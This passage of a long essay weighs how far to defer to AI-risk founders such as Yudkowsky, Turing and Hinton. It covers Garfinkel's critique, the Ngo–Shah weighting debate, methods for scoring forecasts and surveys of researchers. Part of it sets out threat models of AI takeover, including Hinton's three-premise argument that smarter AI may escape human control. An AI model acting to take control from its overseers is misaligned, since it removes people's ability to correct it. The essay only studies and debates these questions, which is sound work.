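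Many experts take AI risk seriously, so Yudkowsky's extreme view of its size isn't a case of drift. But his readers had much the same problem as Pauling's, because a brilliant pioneer was very sure of something they couldn't easily check.

### Garfinkel's claim

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he encouraged them to read and reflect on Yudkowsky's arguments. But he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

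Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it. He worried that newcomers might take it on trust that doom is nearly certain, then neglect other dangers or become needlessly anxious.

### The examples in late 2026

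The oldest example is from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. He guessed that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and expected people to destroy the world with it unless superintelligence came first. Nobody has built such machines, so he was clearly wrong. Some readers objected that citing the essay was like citing schoolwork, and Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds organise their working lives around an extinction they expect within a decade, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. It seems fair to count the prediction but give it less weight.

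In 2001 Yudkowsky's small organisation, the Singularity Institute, expected to build an AI that surpassed humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It helped to develop a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had not built such an AI by 2020, and today's AI systems owe little to that work. General AI looks much closer in late 2026 than most people in 2001 would have guessed, so the institute's dates now look less foolish, but its expectation that it would build the AI itself does not.

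The third example is a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power has a few deep insights and writes an AI that improves its own code and soon outstrips everyone else. Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky suggested economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but notes in a footnote that Hanson had supplied the figure. A fair record would include Yudkowsky's reply, also in the footnote, that the figure "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for the period after the AI has nanotechnology.

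*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) makes a more careful comparison, going through the debate claim by claim. (*Foom* is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's intelligence.) This is better than picking examples, because the choice of document limits cherry-picking and both opponents answered the same questions. The comparison put Hanson slightly ahead. The table lists its main questions, plus one about small projects, with the answers as they look now.

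| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI?** | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| **Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains?** | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky was right |
| **Can AI systems easily share what they have learned?** | No | Yes | Hanson was right |
| **Does progress depend on huge computing power?** | No | Largely | Hanson was right |
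| **Does AI need the knowledge that humans have accumulated?** | Not much | Yes | Mostly Hanson |
| **Will one small project leap ahead of everyone?** | Yes | No | It hasn't so far |

Yudkowsky's worst answer was probably the one on computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. He had a point about human knowledge, since in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games. But the language models that came to dominate AI start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

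The last question is still open. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good and Hanson unusually bad at foreseeing how far AI would get, but that a tiny group taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released its language model GPT-2, and perhaps sixty for GPT-3. When GPT-4's list of contributors later came to 290 names, that commenter accepted it as evidence for Christiano's side. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so it is already speeding up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected. But this is happening in very large companies with vast amounts of hardware, and there has been no sudden leap yet.

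Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's use of *coherence arguments*. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent who avoids this and a few other inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical score called utility. The argument is that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses and therefore pursue goals relentlessly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the theorem doesn't specify what the score measures, so even a robot that only twitches is maximising a score that is higher when it twitches.

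After reading comments by Shah and others, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant something more defensible, and said he might drop the example. AI agents now pursue goals through long tasks, but companies train them to do this, so their behavior isn't proof that an argument from the theorem alone was right. The example shouldn't count for much either way.

Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky treated the AI risk arguments of the early 2010s as almost decisive shouldn't count against Yudkowsky's track record either, because it is a dispute about arguments that no outcome has settled. Yudkowsky recalls putting the probability of doom at around 50 per cent at the time. Garfinkel thinks the arguments, which relied heavily on a very sudden takeoff, didn't justify a figure that high, and he may be right. His sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the misses into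 account. When Yudkowsky discussed his early mistakes, he mostly asked why he had been slow to see that alignment was hard, not why he had been so sure about technology.

### The missing total

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", said a full survey would surely look better, and gave himself about a 50 per cent chance of needing to correct something in the post. This candour is admirable, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a total count of Yudkowsky's predictions, which nobody seems to have made. A forecaster who is 95 per cent confident of each prediction has perfect *calibration* if 95 per cent of them come true. Six misses would therefore be perfect out of 120 predictions but dreadful out of twelve. Without a count, nobody can say which is closer to Yudkowsky's record.

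After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that the post did not do enough to support its main claim, and that he had never properly weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and early insights. He also explained that reading old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that some dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage, and that he had chosen the examples that first came to mind.

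He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic predictions. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Founders may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were too confident to wait for the evidence. If a hundred people each commit to a different unproven idea and one idea turns out to matter, the field will remember that idea's founder as a visionary and forget the others, though all of them were equally rash. People who first doubted an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

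So the examples are a decent reason not to believe doom is nearly certain just because Yudkowsky says so, but they aren't enough to show that his opinion deserves only ordinary weight.

### Finding questions and answering them

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the best case for giving Yudkowsky extra weight. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, he wrote that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. Ngo thinks producing original ideas is *heavy-tailed*, meaning a very few people come up with most of the valuable ones. This is hard to see in hindsight, because the arguments for AI risk now seem obvious and we struggle to imagine how badly most of us would have done at inventing them.

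Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for choosing which of a vast number of possible ideas to take seriously. For that purpose, he would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views over almost anyone else's.

He also pointed out a problem with comparing people's stated probabilities. Some thinkers report the probability their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust it towards everyone else's. The adjusted probabilities will usually look more sensible. But if everybody defers to people who have themselves deferred, nobody adds any information, and the people who think for themselves in public lose influence for doing so.

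Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker's probability estimates need not be especially good. By 2022 most of his readers already took AI risk seriously. They needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent, and Yudkowsky's originality in raising the risk did little to help them decide.

Scott Alexander's *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* supports Ngo about ideas and Garfinkel about probabilities. Alexander imagines a black box that produces mostly false hypotheses, which is valuable only because its owner can test them. Nobody can test a 99 per cent chance of extinction that way, but readers can test some of the premises behind it, such as whether training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intended. Alexander's argument is therefore a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but not to adopt his estimate.

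The dispute resumed in November 2025 with *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did. The researcher calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI, but regrets that so many people followed him into technical research and so few tried to persuade the world not to build dangerous systems. The researcher proposes that people say when they are deferring, so that others can respond to "Yudkowsky thinks so" instead of "everyone thinks so".

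In the comments, Wei Dai, another early writer on AI risk, disputed the premise. Dai listed decisions by Yudkowsky that had seemed mistaken even at the time, including the plan for a small team to win the race to build AI. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a direction. If so, people who deferred to Yudkowsky about what to do were relying on his weaker skill.

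### Advice in place of probabilities

Ngo worked out his alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He thinks readers who can't merge several experts' views into one should ask what each expert would advise and combine the advice, rather than average the experts' probabilities. In one of his examples, a student is considering applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will probably get in but regret going, and another thinks the student would love it but has almost no chance of getting in.

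Suppose "probably" means 90 per cent and "almost no chance" means 10 per cent. Each adviser then gives the student a 9 per cent chance of getting in and being happy there. But if we average their answers to each question, we get 50 per cent for both, and multiplying these gives 25 per cent. That is almost three times the chance either adviser gives, although both would have said not to put much effort into the application.

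Overconfidence does less harm under this approach. People who think a danger is 90 per cent likely and people who think it is 50 per cent likely will often recommend the same work. Someone who rejects every extreme claim will usually be right, but may miss an important one that is true. Ngo would therefore give a thinker more credit for predictions that were new and pointed in the right direction than for precise calibration.

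Shah thought this suited researchers better than people who have to make decisions now. For example, a funder might consider moving nearly all its biosecurity money to AI. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so the funder should multiply the value of that work by the chance of surviving AI. If the chance of doom from AI is 50 per cent, the multiplier is 0.5. If it is 99.99 per cent, the figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, the multiplier is 0.0001, 5,000 times smaller.

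Shah had heard this figure second-hand and became less sure of it during the discussion. At 99 per cent the multiplier would be 0.01, only fifty times smaller than at 50 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be only five times smaller. The funder's decision may therefore depend on whether Yudkowsky means 99 or 99.99 per cent, and probably no one can judge the future of AI that precisely.

### Ngo's sum

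Ngo replied with a calculation about another of Shah's cases, a hypothetical organisation that would help Yudkowsky work more effectively. He assumed its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were correct. If Yudkowsky were 90 per cent sure of those claims and Ngo 10 per cent, switching entirely from Ngo's view to Yudkowsky's would make the organisation look nine times as valuable.

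Nobody was proposing to switch entirely, however. A cautious admirer might halve Yudkowsky's 90 per cent to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30 per cent of the weight, and give the remaining 70 per cent to researchers who agree with Ngo:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

Someone who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would be left with 0.1. The admirer therefore values the organisation about twice as highly, a difference that Ngo considers negligible compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment work.

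More generally, if *w* is the weight on Yudkowsky, *y* his credence, *k* the correction for overconfidence and *o* the credence of the other researchers, the ratio between the two valuations is

1 + *w*(*ky*/*o* − 1).

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | Probability that the key claims are right | Ratio to the others' view |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.205 | 2.05 |
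| **Weight of 10 per cent on Yudkowsky** | 0.135 | 1.35 |
| **Weight of 60 per cent on Yudkowsky** | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| **No correction for overconfidence** | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| **Others give the claims 1 per cent** | 0.142 | 14.2 |
| **Others give the claims 0.1 per cent** | 0.136 | 136 |

Ngo's result is modest mostly because he assumed the other researchers gave the claims a 10 per cent chance. No amount of deference can make a claim that starts at 10 per cent more than ten times as probable. If the other researchers thought the claims very unlikely, even a small weight on Yudkowsky's view would change the answer a lot.

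The sum also misrepresents Garfinkel slightly. He wanted to give Yudkowsky the same weight as other serious thinkers, rather than none. If ten people are weighted equally, and Yudkowsky's estimate is left uncorrected at 90 per cent while the other nine are at 10 per cent, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This is close to the 0.205 of Ngo's admirer, so in this example the two sides would hardly disagree about the organisation.

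Shah objected that the calculation includes only how likely people are to be right, though they may also disagree about how much good a project would do. He had heard, again second-hand, that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk by perhaps ten percentage points with more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field, even fully funded, might cut it by 0.01 points. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. If Yudkowsky did believe it, the calculation omits a thousandfold difference in expected benefit.

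Even so, a twofold difference in probability changes only close decisions. Suppose the organisation would do *m* times as much good as the funder's next best option if Yudkowsky's key claims are right, and none if they are wrong. A funder who gives the claims a probability of 0.1 should choose it when *m* is above 10, and one who gives them 0.205 should choose it when *m* is above about 5, so they disagree only when *m* is between about 5 and 10. If the other researchers had given the claims a probability of 0.001, the two funders would disagree whenever *m* was between about 7 and 1,000, which probably includes a lot of grants. Ngo is therefore right about claims that other researchers find fairly plausible, and Shah is right about claims they find nearly incredible.

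Towards the end of the exchange, Shah restated Ngo's proposal as choosing a panel of advisers, giving each a weight, and letting each direct a matching share of the resources. Ngo accepted this with some amendments. Yudkowsky's exact credences matter less on such a panel, but his weight still matters, since cutting it from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the resources.

Ngo wanted the weights to reflect how well each person's past advice would have worked. Shah agreed that this would be the best guide but thought it extremely hard to judge. Ngo's example was Yudkowsky's call for people to start technical alignment research early, which Ngo thought he and Shah both considered clearly good. But a commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* suspected that a main effect of Yudkowsky's warnings was to draw young people into building AI. Judging advice means guessing what would have happened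 without it, whereas a prediction usually has an outcome that both sides can look up.

### A critic who took the risk seriously

People can have a low opinion of Yudkowsky's judgement without dismissing AI risk. In August 2023 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, which attacked Yudkowsky's views on consciousness and decision theory, among other things. The post scored 47 on the forum where Garfinkel's post had appeared and minus 32 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded.

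The same blogger later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. The blogger multiplied the chances that people build superintelligent agents (90 per cent), that ordinary training fails to align them (30 per cent), that better methods also fail (30 per cent), that no alarming incident leads to a shutdown (40 per cent) and that the AI is able to defeat humanity (80 per cent). Although the blogger had called Yudkowsky egregiously wrong and still rejected near-certainty of catastrophe, they considered even this risk outrageous, added about 8 per cent for people misusing AI, and encouraged readers to work on alignment.

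Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks the estimate is far too low. He argues that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who divides an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely. He adds that some routes to disaster may skip a stage. The method is sensitive to the probability chosen for each stage. Five stages at 80 per cent each give a 33 per cent chance of disaster, and five at 90 per cent give 59 per cent.

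Harms's view on deference is close to Garfinkel's, though. He wrote that a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors is mistaken, since no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone that confident. He said the authors became pessimistic after years of looking for solutions and not finding any. Their readers haven't had that experience and can't easily check the conclusions the authors drew from it.

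### Scoring a record

Jotto999, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that Yudkowsky implied he had a great forecasting record without having made the predictions to support it. The post said "claimed" until a commenter pointed out that the quotations didn't go that far. Another commenter warned against judging after the fact whose worldview made events less surprising. Such a judgment is almost as easy to make up as a justification for the worldview itself.

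Yudkowsky does have at least one forecast with a clear result. In 2021 he and Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists his own probability as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as at least 16 per cent. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano agreed that AI had met the target.

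A simple count of hits would mark both of them wrong, because both thought a gold medal unlikely. It is fairer to compare the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂(founder's probability ÷ contemporary's probability).

Yudkowsky's score is log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, his score would have been log₂(0.84 ÷ 0.92), or about −0.13 bits.

One commenter's forecast of 30 per cent would have beaten Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits. Christiano accepted that readers should not update much on a single bet, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. He had also given less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that this problem was much harder than any AI had solved before, and that the other five were no harder than problems AI could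 already solve.

A founder's score also depends on which contemporaries the founder is compared with. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament, including specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A founder who expected fast progress will therefore look better beside superforecasters than beside AI researchers who also expected it. A good score on the speed of progress is also weak evidence of how likely AI is to kill everyone.

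A fair scoring would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the documents before looking for hits or misses, and take every checkable claim from them.
2. Write down the probability the founder gave. If the founder used only words, decide what number "almost certainly" stands for before looking up the outcome.
3. Find what contemporaries said about the same question at about the same time.
4. Score the claims that have resolved, and say how many have not.
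5. Keep separate totals for different subjects and periods, so that a forecast made at twenty doesn't count as evidence about a forty-year-old without anyone noticing.
6. Make a separate list of important questions the founder raised before others did.

The last list also needs a total of all the questions the founder raised, because raising three important questions out of five is a rarer gift than raising three out of five hundred. Yudkowsky would probably do well on this list, since he was warning about alignment when most people thought general AI was impossible, unimportant or a long way off.

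The table below compares the scores of an invented founder and an invented contemporary on four claims. In the last column, the reader has halved the founder's credences before scoring them, as in Ngo's sum.

| Claim | Happened? | Founder | Contemporary | Founder's score | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | 90% | 50% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| **B** | Yes | 90% | 30% | +1.6 | +0.6 |
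| **C** | No | 90% | 40% | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| **D** | No | 99% | 50% | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−5.8** | **+0.3** |

The founder scores much worse than the contemporary, almost entirely because of the 99 per cent credence on claim D. If the founder's credences are halved, the founder scores slightly better, mainly because of claim B, which the contemporary thought unlikely. So Ngo's idea of correcting for overconfidence and then deferring can work, provided the overconfidence is fairly steady. But a reader who chooses the correction after seeing these four results can easily find one that favours the founder. A better method is to estimate the correction from half of the record and test it on the other half.

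## Applying the test to founders of AI

Alan Turing, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton all did founding work in AI, and each has held a view that critics find bizarre, mistaken or dangerous. Turing believed in telepathy. Hinton thinks that AI might take over and that chatbots have experiences, and he once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Sutton thinks people should accept AI as their successor. The test should also apply to Yann LeCun, who considers the danger of an AI takeover nonsense, because any discount for founders who warn of disaster should extend to founders who rule it out.

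### Turing and telepathy

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections to thinking machines, the ninth of which was based on extrasensory perception. He wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and that the objection was "quite a strong one".

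Turing worried that telepathy would spoil the imitation game. In his example, the interrogator asks for the suits of 400 playing cards held out of sight. Random guessing should get about 100 right. Turing imagined a telepathic man who got 130 right and a computer that got 104. Guessing would get 130 or more right in fewer than one in a thousand such trials, so the interrogator could tell the two apart. Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

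Most of Turing's 1950 paper does not depend on its discussion of telepathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls that discussion the strangest part of the paper and points out that telepathy has no statistical support today. It also considers whether Turing was joking, but he gave readers little sign that he was.

| Part of the paper | What it rests on | Without telepathy |
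|---|---|---|
| **The game as a substitute for "Can machines think?"** | Reasoning that any reader can assess | Unchanged |
| **A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other** | Mathematics | Unchanged |
| **Replies to the other eight objections** | Mostly reasoning | Unchanged |
| **The plan to build a simple "child machine" and teach it** | A suggestion that others could try | Unchanged |
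| **The ninth objection** | Reports of telepathy experiments | Disappears |
| **The telepathy-proof room** | The ninth objection | Unnecessary |

Telepathy counted against Turing's conclusion, so his case is slightly stronger without it. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) divides his paper into about three pages of proposal, six of science and eighteen of discussion, and telepathy fills only a few paragraphs of the discussion.

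One of Turing's other replies does rest on his word. He answered the objection that machines never surprise us by saying that they surprised him "with great frequency", because he did his calculations in a hurry. He joked that this carelessness should not cast doubt on his testimony that he was surprised. A reader who distrusts that testimony because Turing believed in telepathy can ask any programmer whether machines surprise them.

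Turing's forecasts need separate treatment. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with roughly 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Most commentators think no program managed this by 2000. Chatbots can do it now, but they need more than a thousand times as much storage. Turing was too optimistic about the date and the hardware, but these mistakes were unrelated to his views on telepathy.

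How foolish the belief was in 1950 also matters. Moravec writes in *Ghosts among the philosophers* that biology, psychology and physics departments had already pushed psychical research to the margins, though some eminent Cambridge philosophers still took it seriously. Turing cited no experiments, but Scientific American's *Brilliant Scientists Are Open-Minded about Paranormal Stuff, So Why Not You?* reports that the card-guessing studies of the American researcher J. B. Rhine had apparently impressed him.

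Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, ran the leading British experiments of the time, but he cheated. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, which draws on the work of the Society for Psychical Research, describes one woman who made over 33,000 guesses for him and got 25 per cent right, when chance would give 20. That is more than 22 standard deviations above chance, so luck cannot explain it. In 1978 a researcher named Markwick examined copies of earlier score sheets, which Soal's team had posted to a Cambridge philosopher for safekeeping, and found that Soal had reused sequences of supposedly random digits and inserted extra digits that nearly always matched the guesses.

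Statistics like these can be overwhelming evidence against luck but poor evidence for telepathy, because fraud would produce them too. If Turing had Soal's results in mind, he was trusting Soal's honesty, and nobody had yet exposed the fraud. He was wrong, and most scientists of the time would have told him so. But he was credulous for only a few paragraphs and did not spend years defending the claim, so this does not count as drift.

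### Hinton's warning about takeover

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Nobody seems to have published a substantial argument that he has Nobel disease, and the timing would weaken such an argument. He made his prediction about radiologists in 2016, began warning the public about AI when he left Google in May 2023, and said in lectures before winning the prize that chatbots could have subjective experience.

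He gave a short version of the takeover argument in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded that December. It has three premises:

1. Researchers are building systems that will be more intelligent than people.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example Hinton knows is a baby controlling its mother, and evolution had to work hard to produce that.
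3. Engineers cannot simply write obedience into a neural network, because it extracts its structure from data and nobody programs the result.

Hinton concluded that we don't know what will happen and should do a lot of basic research on staying in control of AI. He called people crazy if they are sure that AI will take over or sure that everything will be fine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years.

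The third premise is about Hinton's own subject, and other researchers can check it without trusting him. The second is weaker because it generalises from animals and people, whose aims come from evolution, and it has exceptions that Hinton doesn't discuss. For example, company directors often control engineers cleverer than themselves because they control the money and can fire people. The question is whether such arrangements would work on something far more intelligent than any engineer. None of the premises yields a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, so the number is Hinton's judgement, which listeners have to take on trust.

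Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, puts the risk at 20 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But Bengio has been close to Hinton's work for decades, so his agreement may not be independent. Better evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *FAQ* reports that the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023. In 2016 Hinton still thought superintelligence was a long way off, so the researchers can't have got the idea from him.

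Hinton regrets not worrying sooner, which is an admission that for most of his career he misjudged how fast his field was moving. In the interview he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people between about 2028 and 2043, so it is too early to score that forecast. In May 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. Six months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the prediction now looks cautious.

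Hinton's description of his own character in the interview is less reassuring. He said he was "very good at ignoring what other people say" and traced this to two childhood experiences. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he thought everyone around him was wrong. Then he heard a radio debate about continental drift, which nearly all geologists rejected but which turned out to be true. This stubbornness helped him when most computer scientists thought neural networks were hopeless, but it could just as easily keep someone attached to a mistake. He added that most ideas that go against the consensus are wrong, and that a scientist should persist with one only until they find out why.

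### Does building neural networks confer foresight?

The technology newsletter Disconnect made the critics' case shortly after the prize. It accepted that Hinton had made important contributions, but denied that they qualify him to predict AI's consequences for society. It accused him of falling for the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to see understanding in a program that has none. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose creator was asked by his secretary to leave the room while she talked to it. The linguist Emily Bender added that people like Hinton would rather fight an imaginary villain than look at their own part in present harms.

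The first complaint is fair but limited. A Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is a poor reason to adopt Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent, and his own regrets support the critics on this point. But the complaint does not affect his argument, because a reader can assess its three premises without believing that Hinton has any foresight. Knowing how neural networks learn is also directly relevant to whether their makers can predict what they will do.

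The charge about ELIZA is less convincing now than when it was made. ELIZA's users imagined its intelligence, but a proof that a separate program has checked line by line doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. *Disconnect* also claimed that most experts still regarded the danger as science fiction, although a large survey had shown otherwise a year earlier.

### Chatbots and subjective experience

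Hinton's main argument that chatbots have subjective experience is a thought experiment about a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Somebody puts an object in front of the chatbot, and it points to the object correctly. They then secretly put a prism over the camera, and it points to the wrong place. Once they explain the trick, the chatbot says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using those words exactly as people do.

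After Hinton said in May 2026 that AI companies were creating "beings", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. This is a good objection if the chatbot's words are meant as evidence of something going on inside it. Its makers trained it on human descriptions of illusions, so it would probably say the same thing with or without any experience, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

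Hinton would answer that he isn't inferring anything hidden. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he denies that people have an inner theatre where experiences appear. On this view, to report a subjective experience is to describe how the world would have to be for one's senses to be telling the truth. If this fully explains subjective experience in people, a chatbot that makes such reports correctly lacks nothing that subjective experience requires. Hinton's argument therefore depends mostly on a controversial theory of the mind, and expertise in training networks gives him little authority on it, although he started out in psychology.

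Hinton's view that some AI systems are already conscious is the closest he comes to a fringe view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, though 39 per cent said so of future systems. The survey predates modern chatbots, so the first figure may well be out of date. Unlike HIV denial, the view has not failed a test, because there is no agreed test for AI consciousness.

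Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about "beings". That seems mistaken, because none of the three premises of the takeover argument is about experience. Chess programs beat people without feeling anything (as far as anyone knows), and an AI could take control of a power grid in the same way.

### Radiologists and other jobs

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that within five years AI would be better than they were at reading scans, though he said it might take ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to more than 400, so any student who took his advice passed up a profession that was still hiring.

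The forecast combined a claim within Hinton's field, about how well neural networks can recognise patterns in images, with one outside it, about how many radiologists hospitals need. That number also depends on how many scans doctors order, who is liable for mistakes, and how much time radiologists spend advising colleagues and carrying out procedures. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Unlike Pauling and Duesberg, he admitted his error, though his claim to be right about the direction is hard to refute if it comes without a date.

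Hinton now makes a much larger forecast, that companies will use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment while profits soar. He blames this on capitalism rather than on the technology. Labour economists are the relevant experts here, so his opinion deserves less weight than it does on neural networks, and his mistaken radiology forecast reduces that weight further. That mistake is much weaker evidence against his argument about AI takeover, which doesn't depend on predicting what hospitals or employers will do.

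Geoffrey Hinton said in November 2026 that AI could trigger a crisis late that year or in 2027, with widespread power cuts and serious disruption to finance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, a Turkish report of an interview with the Guardian. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he compares the coming accident to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The deadline makes the forecast easier to score, but "could" makes it hard to prove wrong, so anyone keeping his record should ask him for a probability before the end of 2027.

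### Where researchers stand on AI risk

Whether Hinton's warning is "fringe" depends on what other researchers think. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the answers of 1,321 of these researchers to one version of the question. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is above the median but well inside that range.

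(The same paper put the question to 241 language models, which gave about 10 per cent. Since language models learn from what people write, this adds little independent support.)

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded, so others who shared his objection may also have stayed away. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that very few people dropped out when they reached the extinction questions, and that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent.

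That last point is quite persuasive, because such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to sound an alarm. Even on the absurd assumption that every researcher who didn't respond would have put the chance below 10 per cent, about 6 per cent of all those invited (0.15 × 0.38) would still have put it at 10 per cent or higher.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) seems at first to contradict all this. In mid-2024 they asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came top at 10.6 per cent, while 8.8 per cent named misinformation and 7.1 per cent named jobs. They take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology, and they criticise Grace's team for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future.

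But somebody can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now, so a question about people's top worry doesn't measure how many dismiss the others. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4 per cent of those invited. The result is still evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

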